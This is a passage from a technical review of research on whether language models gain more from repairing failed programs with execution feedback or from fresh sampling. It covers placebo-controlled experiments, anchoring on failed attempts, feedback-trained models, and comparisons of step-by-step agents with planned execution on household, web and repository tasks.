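Chains of revisions that use no execution feedback can also stall. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) found that 53.8% of chains on maths problems and games settled into a narrow set of answers within four steps. When the chains switched to a different model partway through, they reached correct answers on 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than parallel sampling did with the same compute. Like the repair-tree result, this suggests that revision works better when something keeps the attempts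 varied.

Some newer models do better with repair than with fresh samples. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips, tested seven models with five calls per task. Four did better with repair, and the largest gain was 9.9 points, for Qwen3.6-Plus. Two did better with fresh samples, including GPT-5.4, which did 5.6 points better that way. One showed almost no difference. Stronger models did not consistently do better with repair.

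Which method does better also depends on the type of task. Adnan and Kuhn took the tasks their repair loop had failed to solve and compared six fresh samples with a new repair loop of up to six calls. The new loop showed the model its program annotated with an execution trace, a record of the values its variables took during a failing test. On BigCodeBench, repair with traces solved 299 of 1,014 tasks (29.5%), and fresh samples solved 227 (22.4%). (The abstract gives 26.7% for traces, but the counts for the four models add up to 299.) On HumanEval, repair with traces solved only one more task than fresh samples. On LiveCodeBench, fresh samples solved 29 of 449 tasks and repair with traces solved 22, a difference small enough to be chance.

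Repair's advantage on BigCodeBench grew with model size. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models, the share solved by fresh samples fell from 26% to 16%, while the share solved by repair with traces fell only from 29% to 27%. The tasks a larger model leaves unsolved are harder, so fresh samples solve fewer of them and repair needs a lower success rate to do better.

Fresh sampling also requires a reliable way to pick the right sample. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) had GPT-4o write database queries and kept the first of three that returned any result. This scored 0.467 on a measure of overlap with the reference query, below both a single query (0.527) and a query corrected with feedback from the database (0.542). A query can return a result and still be wrong, so the low score reflects the selection rule more than the sampling.

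For agents, the comparison is between one long session and several independent ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 tasks. The tasks have no pass mark, so each submission gets a score, such as a program's speed. The researchers converted the rankings into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

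Their baseline needs no experiment. If n attempts and m attempts all come from the same distribution, the best of the n + m is equally likely to be any one of them. The group of n therefore wins with probability n / (n + m), which on the Elo scale is a lead of

400 × log₁₀(n / m).

Making ten times as many independent attempts therefore adds 400 points on any task. Several agents initially improved faster than this, but all four were improving more slowly by the end of the budget. On one packing puzzle, the Kimi Code agent's rate of improvement fell below the baseline after 38 million tokens. With 100 million tokens in total, three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, or about 82% of comparisons won, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. Each session was itself an agent working with feedback, so the result supports restarting the loop occasionally rather than removing feedback.

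None of these studies reruns the repair tree on current models, so the exact figures from 2023 are untested. Later work still supports the broader conclusion that, at equal cost, repair is sometimes better than fresh sampling and sometimes worse, and that the differences are usually much smaller than the gains over a single answer. It has not confirmed the stronger claim that fresh sampling is generally better. Fresh sampling did better than repair in Gu and colleagues' tests of reasoning models, but worse for most of the models in *CUDABeaver*.

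### Samples, tokens, money or time

"Equal cost" has meant different things in these studies. Suppose a task description has 200 tokens and a program has 300. A repair prompt adds the failed program and a 100-token error message, and the model writes an 80-token explanation before its new program. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the costs are:

| Unit | One fresh program | One repair | Ratio |
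|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Generated tokens | 300 | 380 | 1.27 |
| All tokens | 500 | 980 | 1.96 |
| Money, in units of one input token | 1,700 | 2,500 | 1.47 |

If repair and fresh sampling tie when each gets the same number of programs, repair would therefore lose by the measure in every other row. With reasoning models, repair may win instead, because these models think less before a retry than before a fresh attempt.

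Olausson and colleagues repeated their analysis using the number of generated tokens, including those in explanations, as the measure of cost, and found the same overall trends. Repair looked somewhat worse when the system tried programs one at a time and stopped at the first success, especially where fresh samples already did well.

At very small budgets, the unit used to measure cost can determine whether repair or fresh sampling does better. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) tested a method that rewrites only the part of a program where the tests suggest the fault lies. This took about 22 generated tokens per attempt, compared with 371 for a whole new program. Below 372 tokens, only the short edits fit the budget, and they solved 6.8% of the tasks. Above that, fresh programs solved more tasks at every budget. One fresh program per task solved 10.1%, more than 16 short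 edits did.

For agents, the largest accounting question is how to count text that the model rereads at every step. Providers can cache this text, which makes rereading it cheaper. Liu and colleagues count cached tokens in their main results, and argue that counting them shifts the curves along the budget axis without changing their shape. But the shift is large. In one set of Kimi Code runs, the shortest session reached 100 million tokens, of which only about 3 million were uncached.

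*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counts generated tokens instead of time, because time depends on the hardware and on how much work can run in parallel. Generated tokens are probably the best single unit for judging whether an error message helped the model. The count includes explanations and reasoning and doesn't change with a provider's prices, although it ignores the length of prompts. Someone choosing a product will care more about money and waiting time. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) recommends reporting samples, tokens, calls, time and monetary cost together, which would let readers check whether a result depends on the unit.

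Fresh samples have the clearest advantage over repair when cost is measured in elapsed time. With enough hardware, five fresh programs can run in parallel and take about as long as one, while each repair has to wait for the previous test result. *SWE-Lego* (2026) compared combinations of longer sessions and parallel runs that took equal time on SWE-bench Verified. Extra turns helped most when sessions were short. Once the gain from extra turns levelled off, most further improvement came from running more sessions in parallel and using a verifier to choose among their patches.

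## Placebo experiments on what a model gains from reading its errors

Repair can do no better than resampling even when the error message helps. Suppose resampling without feedback fixes 40 of 100 failed programs. Showing the model its failed program might lower that to 30, because the model sticks to a bad approach, and adding the error message might raise it back to 40. The two methods then tie, although the message added ten repairs. To measure the message's effect, an experiment has to keep the failed program in the prompt and replace the real message with one that carries no information about the failure, like a placebo in a drug trial.

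For the median function in the first section, a placebo could be a bare notice that the function is wrong, generic advice in the same layout as the real message, or a real error from an unrelated program. A bare notice is shorter than real feedback and looks different, which might itself affect the model's performance. Generic advice removes most of that difference. An unrelated error looks the most like real feedback, but it can mislead the model. If it does, part of the measured gap between real feedback and the placebo is harm from the placebo.

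### A notice in place of the test output

Verma compared four kinds of retry, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with 378 tasks and many more tests per task. Each model wrote one program per task, then retried each task it had failed up to eight times. Blind resampling reused the original prompt. The placebo condition added the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect. The feedback condition replaced the notice with the failing input, the expected value and the actual value. The reflection condition added an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program. All four conditions started from the same first programs and used a temperature of 0.8 for retries.

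| Model | First program | Blind resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Feedback with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Real feedback scored 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points above the placebo, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The content of the errors therefore made no measurable contribution to the 1.5B model's 12.2-point gain over its one-shot score. Showing the models their failed program measurably lowered scores at the two smaller sizes. The placebo scored 6.1 points below blind resampling at 1.5B and 6.9 points below at 3B. At 7B the gap was 1.9 points, which could be chance.

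Blind resampling also used the fewest tokens at every model size. The 1.5B model generated 63,000 tokens with blind resampling, 129,000 with feedback and 345,000 with reflection. Feedback did not beat blind resampling even though it quoted inputs from the tests that graded the programs, which should have given it an advantage.

### Anchoring

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. A model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it, while a fresh attempt can take a different approach. To measure this, Verma scored how much of the code in each attempt matched the previous attempt in sequence. When the model saw its failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were more than 95% similar to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Reflection reduced these near-copies by about a third.

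In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) looked for the same tendency in the probabilities that a model assigns to its next output. The experiment used six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, acting as agents that call tools such as a calendar or a contact list. Let C be the record of the session before a call, a the call that fails, and o the error message. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

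G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o),

where π is the probability that the model writes the call. If the record of a failure works as intended, the model becomes less likely to repeat the call and G is positive. It was negative for all six models. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of repeating the failed one rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked. This version still produced 83% of the effect, so most of the tendency to repeat the call came from having its text in the prompt. The error message itself slightly increased repetition of tool calls and slightly reduced repetition of faulty Python programs. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, whereas telling the model not to repeat the call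 did not reduce it.

Deleting the failure and starting again led to the most repetition, which seems to conflict with Verma's results. The results differ because Gumaan's agents always chose the most probable output, so the same prompt produced the same failed call, whereas Verma's retries had some randomness.

Larger models copied less in Gumaan's tests, but the largest had only 1.7 billion parameters, and Gumaan advises against extrapolating the trend. Verma's data extend to somewhat larger models. Near-copies were about as common at every size, but they hurt performance less in better models. Across six configurations, the correlation between a model's one-shot score and its loss from seeing the failed program had a magnitude of 0.96. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed program is a better starting point, so sticking to it does less damage.

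Much of that correlation is arithmetic, however. A model that solves more tasks at first has fewer failures to retry, so its loss across the whole benchmark would shrink even if the harm per failure stayed the same. Dividing by the share of tasks that each model first failed removes this effect:

| Model | One-shot score | Loss, as a share of all tasks | Loss, as a share of failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
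| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8% | 17.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B, full precision | 56.1% | 7.9% | 18.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B, compressed | 56.6% | 6.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9% | 6.5% |

The correlation then drops to about 0.6. The four smaller configurations lost about the same amount per failure, although one of them started from a score of 20% and the others from nearly 60%. Only the two largest models lost clearly less. Anchoring may well lower scores less as models improve, but only those two models support that in this experiment.

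### When the content of an error helps

Unlike Verma, İşcan found a benefit from the content of the feedback. The experiment tested three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on only the hard cases from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each case paired one model with one task, and it counted as hard if none of eight earlier programs had passed the basic tests. The model made four new attempts at each of the 290 cases in every condition. A case counted as solved if at least one program passed both the basic tests and a further set that never appeared in any prompt.

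| Added to the task description | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and execution facts | 26 |
| Execution facts alone | 15 |
| Failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 8 |

The execution facts were up to six of the tests that the program had failed. The placebo prompt had the same failed program, instruction and number of bullet points, but its bullets contained generic requirements. The model solved 22 cases only with the real facts and 7 only with the placebo. A split at least this favourable to the facts would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

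Adding the facts only offset the harm of showing the failed program. Prompts with both the facts and the program tied with blind resampling, which used much shorter prompts (about 400 characters on average, compared with nearly 1,500). Prompts with the facts alone led to 11 fewer solved cases than blind resampling, though that gap could be due to chance.

The two tied conditions mostly solved different cases, with only 6 in common, but this doesn't show that feedback solves problems that fresh samples cannot. When success is this rare, two nearly identical methods will also solve mostly different cases. İşcan also ran blind resampling with one added instruction, to write a corrected and different solution. This version solved 23 cases, only 8 of which were among the 26 that plain blind resampling had solved.

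The disagreement with Verma is smaller than it looks, because a small benefit from the feedback's content would fit both sets of results. The facts accounted for a net 15 extra fixes among 290 failures, or about 5%. Verma's 1.5B model failed 164 tasks at first, so the same effect would fix eight or nine more tasks and raise the benchmark score by a little over 2 points, which Verma's experiment could easily have missed. Across Verma's six configurations, real feedback scored 0 to 2.6 points above the placebo.

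İşcan's later samples give that benefit less support. In a separate set of 60 cases, the model solved three with the placebo but not with the facts, and one with the facts but not with the placebo. A follow-up used 69 cases in which an earlier program had passed at least a third of the basic tests, where feedback had looked most promising. The model solved only one more of these with the facts than with the placebo. Showing it a trace of what its program had returned also led to one more solved case than the placebo for that trace. None of these samples is large enough to overturn the main result, but together they make it look fragile.

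The same pattern appears more strongly in a larger model. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. It used problems that were difficult for its models and gave each model four attempts per condition. Every prompt in the table included an instruction to write a correct and complete proof. The placebo errors, which came from other problems, resembled the real ones in type and length.

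| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |
| Notice, own failed proof and its real error | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, own failed proof and another problem's error | 27 | 12 |
| Notice and real error, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
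| Notice and another problem's error, without the proof | 47 | 32 |

Both models did much worse with their own failed proof in the prompt, but not with a proof of another theorem. This rules out the explanation that a longer prompt distracts the model. Verma had similarly found that adding two solved examples from other tasks made no measurable difference. DeepSeek-Prover copied its failed proof exactly in 61% of attempts, and Qwen in 17%. With another theorem's proof in the prompt, both rates fell below 2%.

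For Qwen, the real error undid most of the damage, and an error from another problem undid much less. Without the failed proof, the real error did no better than the one from another problem. DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from real errors, with or without the failed proof. Neither model did measurably better with any form of feedback than with the plain instruction.

Qwen's recovery also came mainly from problems with one kind of mistake. In 50 of the problems, the failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version that the checker rejects. Qwen solved 25 of these with the real error, 15 with a wrong one and 8 with none. On the other 117 problems, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The error messages helped mainly by revealing that the proof used obsolete syntax, which one line in the original prompt might have done.

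### Hints that suit any failure

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested how closely feedback has to match the failure. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short programs for a simulated robot arm, which had to lift a cube or stack it on another. After a failure, rules assigned one of 14 labels, and a lookup table supplied a prewritten hint for that label. The hint for "released after lift", for example, was to keep the gripper closed after lifting. The simulator then reset the scene and the model wrote a new program, usually without seeing the old one.

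The comparison covered 252 initial failures, with up to five retries for each:

| Added to the prompt for each retry | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 68.3% |
| Hint for the actual failure | 85.3% |
| Hint for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed hint per task | 86.1% |
| Repetition of rules already in the prompt | 61.1% |
| Hint for the actual failure, with the failed program and a request to edit it | 21.4% |

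The hints added 17 points over blind resampling, but hints for the wrong failure worked just as well. Without the wrong hints as a control, the experiment would have seemed to show that feedback works. The uncertainty in the difference between the two kinds of hint runs from 6.3 points in favour of the wrong hints to 4.8 points in favour of the right ones, so matching hints to failures could have a modest benefit, but not one that explains most of the gain. Lifting and stacking fail in a few predictable ways, and nearly any of the hints contains something true about how to do the task.

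If so, the hint should help even before the first failure. Aphale and Singh put the fixed hint in the first prompt for 700 new scenes, and first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, the model had succeeded in 92.4% of scenes, compared with 89.6% when it received matched hints after each failure and 73.1% with blind resampling. The new first prompt also had more detailed instructions, so the hint may not explain the whole gain. The information in the hint did come from execution, in a sense, because the researchers had used 40 earlier failures to choose the hint for each task, but it did not have to come from the current failure.

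A hint can also be wrong for the task. On a task where the arm had to pick up a nut by its rim, the hint from the lookup table was to grasp objects at the centre. Recovery was 82.5% with the hints and 97.5% with blind resampling. A 32-billion-parameter model recovered from 52 of its 55 stacking failures both with and without hints.

A placebo message can itself make a model perform worse. Repeating the existing rules did worse than adding nothing. In an earlier run with different wording, generic instructions of the same length as the hints recovered 29.8 points fewer failures than blind resampling did. Li and Li's failure notice also lowered Qwen's score, from 45 problems to 33. Feedback that beats a placebo may therefore still help less than no message, and only a comparison with blind resampling can show this.

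Unlike ordinary execution feedback, which reports what happened, the hints are instructions written by people who knew the task. The experiment shows that gains from "feedback" can come from general advice, but it does not test whether a model can use a raw error message or a log.

### Training a model to use its errors

Models in all of these experiments received feedback that nobody had specifically trained them to use within the experiment. The researchers behind *RLEF*, at Meta, trained two Llama 3.1 models on repair itself. In each training episode, the model writes a program for a contest problem from CodeContests and the system runs it on the public tests. If any test fails, the model receives the failing input with the expected and actual outputs, or the crash report, and tries again. The episode ends when the public tests pass or after three programs. Private tests then help determine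 the reward,

R = r − β log(π / ρ).

Here r is 1 if the final program passes every test and −1 if it fails any, with a penalty of −0.2 for a response that contains no valid code. The second term, in which β is 0.05, discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour by comparing the probability π that the current model gives to its response with the probability ρ that the original model gave it. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-reward responses more likely.

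The table shows the share of test problems solved with one submitted program, which was either chosen from three fresh programs or produced by up to three rounds of repair.

| Model | Fresh programs, before training | Repair, before training | Fresh programs, after training | Repair, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% | 30.3% | 40.1% |

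Training put repair ahead of fresh sampling by 6.3 points for the smaller model and 9.8 points for the larger one. Some of the larger model's improvement came from general practice with contest problems, because training it on single answers alone raised its repair score to 32.9%. Training also seems to have weakened anchoring, since the original models often returned the same program even though the feedback pointed out an error, while the trained models made larger changes.

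A model could gain from repeated attempts without reading the errors, by learning to try something different each time. To check, the researchers gave the trained models feedback from a wrong solution to an unrelated problem. The loop still stopped when a program passed the real public tests, so only the content of the feedback changed. The models then repaired far fewer errors. The chance that a single chain of attempts would end in a correct program fell, and the gap between real and unrelated feedback grew as the chains got longer. The chance that at least one of ten chains would succeed fell only slightly, apparently because the models given unrelated feedback still produced varied guesses, some of which were right.

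This is the best evidence that a trained model can use the content of its errors. Its one weakness is that unrelated errors may mislead the model as well as fail to inform it. In Li and Li's experiment, Qwen scored no lower with wrong errors than with the same prompt and no error. But a model that has learned to rely on feedback is probably easier to mislead, so this result may not apply to the trained model. Testing it with only a failure notice would have settled the matter.

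The researchers did train a separate 8B model with such a notice. After each program, the prompt asked only for another try. The model scored 10.9% on the test problems, compared with 16.0% for the model trained with real feedback. However, it always wrote three programs, even if an earlier one had passed the public tests. The 5-point gap therefore includes the effect of not stopping at the right time as well as the effect of not seeing the errors.

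A model can apparently learn to use retries better when it is told only that its answer was wrong. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained reasoning models with a message such as "Let's try again" after each wrong answer, and their accuracy over several turns rose by up to 14%. The test with unrelated feedback suggests that this kind of learning explains at most part of *RLEF*'s gain.

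### Larger models and longer tasks

Most of these experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Li and Li's 27B model ran with its reasoning mode off, and the 70B model in *RLEF* dates from 2024. Verma and İşcan both used MBPP+ and some of the same models, so their results are not fully independent. The tasks are also short, and the prompt contains nearly everything a fresh attempt needs, so these experiments could miss most of the value of an error message in an unfamiliar codebase.

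The closest thing to a placebo experiment on recent commercial models is by Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini 75 real bugs from Python projects and allowed up to eight steps per attempt, in which the agent could read files, edit them and run the tests. It failed 181 times. Each failure then got a new attempt from the original code, with different records of the old one:

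| Record of the failed attempt | Failures resolved |
|---|---|
| None (plain retry) | 29.8% |
| Digest of the test results | 35.4% |
| Shortened transcript | 39.2% |
| Digest and a lesson written by the model | 39.8% |

Every kind of record did better than a plain retry, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A written lesson on its own did no better than the transcript it summarised, even though writing it required an extra call to the model.

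In a follow-up run, Ye and colleagues added a notice that told the model only that the previous attempt had failed. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 12.2 percentage points more failures with the transcript than with the notice, with a margin of error from 4.2 to 20.0 points. This was the only significant result among twelve planned comparisons, and it came from a run that covered 156 of the 181 failures. For the larger GPT-5.4, the transcript's advantage over the notice was not significant, and the model resolved 7.1 points fewer failures with the notice alone than with a plain retry.

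The result for the smaller model suggests that a record of a failure can be useful beyond showing that the attempt failed. But it answers a different question from Verma's. The agent could run the tests during every new attempt, including the plain retries, so all the conditions had execution feedback. They differed in whether the agent also had a record of feedback from an earlier session. If anything, this made it harder for the transcript to show a benefit, because the agent could rediscover much of the same information in a step or two.

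Some of the apparent gains may also come from overfitting to the tests. Ye and colleagues ran the full test suites on the retries that had fixed the target bug. Among these, retries that had started with the previous attempt's test results more often broke something else. This check was unplanned and shows only an association.

The experiment was too small to settle whether the content helps. Of the 181 failures, the agent resolved 17 in all five conditions and 63 in none, so only the other 101 could show a difference between conditions. Ye and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect smaller than about 10 points would require more than the 75 tasks they used. They knew of no earlier study of agent retries that included a notice-only control, and there appears to be none for the stronger models released since GPT-5.4.

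## Agents compared with one-shot systems on household, web and repository tasks

Unlike the short programs in the placebo experiments, tasks such as finding a tomato in an unfamiliar kitchen or a bug in a large codebase depend on facts that an agent can get only by acting. Agents can therefore show much larger gains over one-shot systems on these tasks, although the two usually differ in more than feedback.

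### ReAct

In ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, a language model alternates between thoughts and actions. A thought is text the model writes for itself, without changing the environment. An action changes something or looks something up, and produces an observation. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes most web agents as versions of this loop.

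One of the tests for ReAct was ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. The agent moves between pieces of furniture, opens containers and handles objects. Here is an invented run in the same style, for the task of putting a clean tomato in the fridge:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tomatoes are often on a countertop. I'll check those first. | go to countertop 1 | There is a mug and a knife. |
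| 2 | | go to countertop 2 | There is a tomato. |
| 3 | I have found the tomato. Next I need to take it and clean it. | take tomato 1 | You pick up the tomato. |
| 4 | | clean tomato 1 with sink 1 | The command fails. |
| 5 | I have to be at the sink to clean it. | go to sink 1 | You arrive at the sink. |

The observations in steps 1 and 2 supply missing input. The tomato was on countertop 2 before the agent acted, and anyone who knew this could have put it in the prompt. The observation in step 4 corrects an error, and it exists only because the agent tried something that didn't work. Some observations do both. For example, an agent that guesses there is a door to the north and walks into a wall learns that its guess was wrong and also learns part of the building's layout.

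Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, on 134 ALFWorld games. The model succeeded in 71% of them with ReAct, which has it write thoughts as well as act, and in 45% when it acted without writing thoughts. Both figures come from the best of six prompts, and ReAct averaged 57% across the six. On WebShop, a simulated online store with 1.18 million products, the model bought an item that met every requirement for 40.0% of 500 requests with ReAct and 30.1% without thoughts.

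Both versions of the agent saw the result of every action, so these gaps measure the value of written reasoning, not feedback. The version without written reasoning often failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of what it had already done.

*StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) later found a similar gap with GPT-3.5, reporting ALFWorld success rates of 41% for acting without thoughts and 64% for ReAct. The paper's own agent, which also restates its goal, location and inventory at every step, reached 77%. All three agents received the same kind of observations, so success can depend heavily on how a model keeps track of them.

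Performance also depends on what the observations contain. *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (2025) describes software that sits between an agent and its environment and makes the environment's messages more informative. Removing the richer messages lowered ALFWorld success by an average of 31.8 points. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the loss was 7.8 points.

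### Answering questions without looking anything up

The ReAct paper does test the effect of observation itself, on two question-answering benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the system must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. ReAct could search Wikipedia, while the comparison systems relied on what the model had learned in training.

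| Method | Looks things up | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Written reasoning, then an answer | No | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Majority vote over 21 reasoned answers | No | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct | Yes | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, with the vote as a fallback if it finds no answer | Yes | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote, with ReAct as a fallback if the answers disagree | Sometimes | 34.2% | 64.6% |

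Compared with reasoning alone, ReAct scored 4.6 points higher on FEVER and 2.0 points lower on HotpotQA. A majority vote over 21 answers per question, generated without looking anything up, did as well as ReAct on FEVER and 6 points better on HotpotQA, though its scores partly reflect the extra attempts. Combining ReAct with the majority vote gave the best results on both benchmarks.

To find out why ReAct did not do better on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from each method. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures for reasoning alone but none for ReAct, because it had access to Wikipedia. Having to search well and interpret the results led to other errors, however. Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone, and ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of its failures followed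 a search that returned nothing useful.

Some of these problems came from a lack of training. When the researchers trained smaller PaLM models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct went from the worst of four methods to the best. A trained 8-billion-parameter model using ReAct outperformed a 62-billion-parameter model using any of the prompting methods. Meta's later *RLEF* experiments had a similar result for code, where repair outperformed fresh sampling only after training.

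A model also gains little from looking up facts it already knows. Current models can answer many HotpotQA questions from memory, so the benchmark is a weaker test of the value of observation than it was in 2022.

### Writing the whole plan in advance

In household and web tasks, the closest equivalent to a one-shot answer is a complete plan made before the agent acts. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls an agent open-loop if it fixes its sequence of actions after one initial observation and ignores later feedback. A closed-loop agent keeps adjusting its next steps to what it observes.

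*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with one-shot systems in a cooking simulator. Its ten tasks, each with ten variations, involved assembling sandwiches and burgers and took 10 to 63 actions with an optimal plan. A run succeeded if it reached the goal within 1.5 times the optimal number of actions.

| Model | Whole plan | Whole plan, predicting the result of each action | One action at a time (ReAct) |
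|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 14% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 10% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 2% | 2% |

The planner received a description of the kitchen at the start, so the 33-point gap for GPT-4o probably has little to do with missing input. In the middle column, the model had to predict what the kitchen would look like after each action. With ReAct, it received the actual result from the simulator, which keeps it from building on its own wrong predictions. If it predicted each result correctly 95% of the time, it would get through 10 actions without a mistake in 60% of runs, but through 40 actions in only 13%.

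GPT-4o's results fit this only loosely. On the four tasks that needed 10 to 15 actions, it succeeded in 17.5% of runs when it planned everything in advance and 62.5% when it acted one step at a time. On the four longest tasks, the figures were 5% and 30%. Feedback helped proportionally more on the longer tasks, but it already helped a lot on the shorter ones. ReAct also called the model once per action instead of once per task, which gave it many more chances to reason.

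Only one of the four models gained much from acting step by step. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse that way because it tended to pursue the goal of the example in its prompt instead of the goal of its assigned task, which the researchers attribute to the example's length. On a second set of tasks, where food took time to cook, GPT-4o succeeded 11% of the time with ReAct and 1% with either kind of plan, and the other models almost never succeeded with any method.

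### Fixed and revised plans with current models

Few practical systems carry out a plan without seeing any results along the way. More often, the choice is between an agent that keeps to its original plan and one that revises it as results come in. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared these two approaches using the same model, tools and limit of 24 environment steps for both. They tested them on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and 204 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use working copies of websites such as an online shop and a forum.

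The table shows average success rates over three runs. In the "subgoals" version, the model divides the task into parts and gives each part to a separate worker. In the "several plans" version, it writes up to four plans and carries out each one from scratch. A judge that can't see the official grade then picks the most promising result.

| Benchmark and model | Plain ReAct | Fixed plan | Revised plan | Subgoals | Several plans |
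|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 55.0% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 11.2% | 51.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 49.5% |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% | 58.0% |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2% | 36.4% | 31.5% | 39.5% | 57.7% |
| WebArena, Gemma-4-26B | 31.8% | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.8% | 30.6% |
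| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 30.3% | 23.9% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 24.7% | 17.0% | 29.0% | 21.1% |

The most direct comparison is between fixed and revised plans. Revising the plan raised all three models' scores on ALFWorld by 3.5 to 11.2 points. On WebArena, the effect ranged from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 7.4, and on SWE-bench Verified from a loss of 7.7 to a gain of 2.3. Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, but the results don't support a general rule that more frequent replanning is better.

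ALFWorld may differ because the agent doesn't know where things are. A plan that starts with taking a mug from the countertop fails if the mug is in a cupboard. A plan for fixing a bug can be vague enough to fit almost anything the agent discovers: find the code, reproduce the problem, change the code, check the result. *From Plan to Action* (2026) found that coding agents tend to go through these stages even without being given a plan.

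In the "fixed plan" column, the agent still acted in the environment as it carried out the plan, and only the plan stayed the same. The column therefore doesn't show performance without feedback. The comparison measures what replanning adds for an agent that already interacts with its environment.

The "several plans" column also includes the benefit of extra attempts. Oota and colleagues tried to separate this by running plain ReAct three times and letting the same judge choose. On ALFWorld, the several-plans version still came out 12 to 38 points ahead. But repeated attempts with another method were just as powerful. Three attempts with subgoals solved 96.3% of the ALFWorld tasks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 89.6% for Qwen and 81.3% for Gemma, all higher than the scores in the last column. (These figures assume that the system can recognise a successful attempt, which the judge could not always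 do.)

### When occasional feedback is enough

An agent can also follow its plan until something goes wrong and only then ask the model for a new one. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* with models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions, such as whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, required several lookups in a database or Wikipedia.

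Acting one step at a time was no more accurate than planning everything at once and replanning after a failure, and it used two to three times as many tokens. This held for both long chains of lookups and questions with many parallel branches. Otani and colleagues suspect that full plans are underrated because earlier studies often gave the planner no way to recover from an error.

The method works because a plan can refer to information that the model hasn't seen. For the Instagram question, the plan is to look up Google, look up Instagram, follow the link from Instagram to its parent company and compare the numbers of employees. The plan can refer to "the output of step 2", and the software fills in the value during execution and passes it directly to the next tool, without going through the model.

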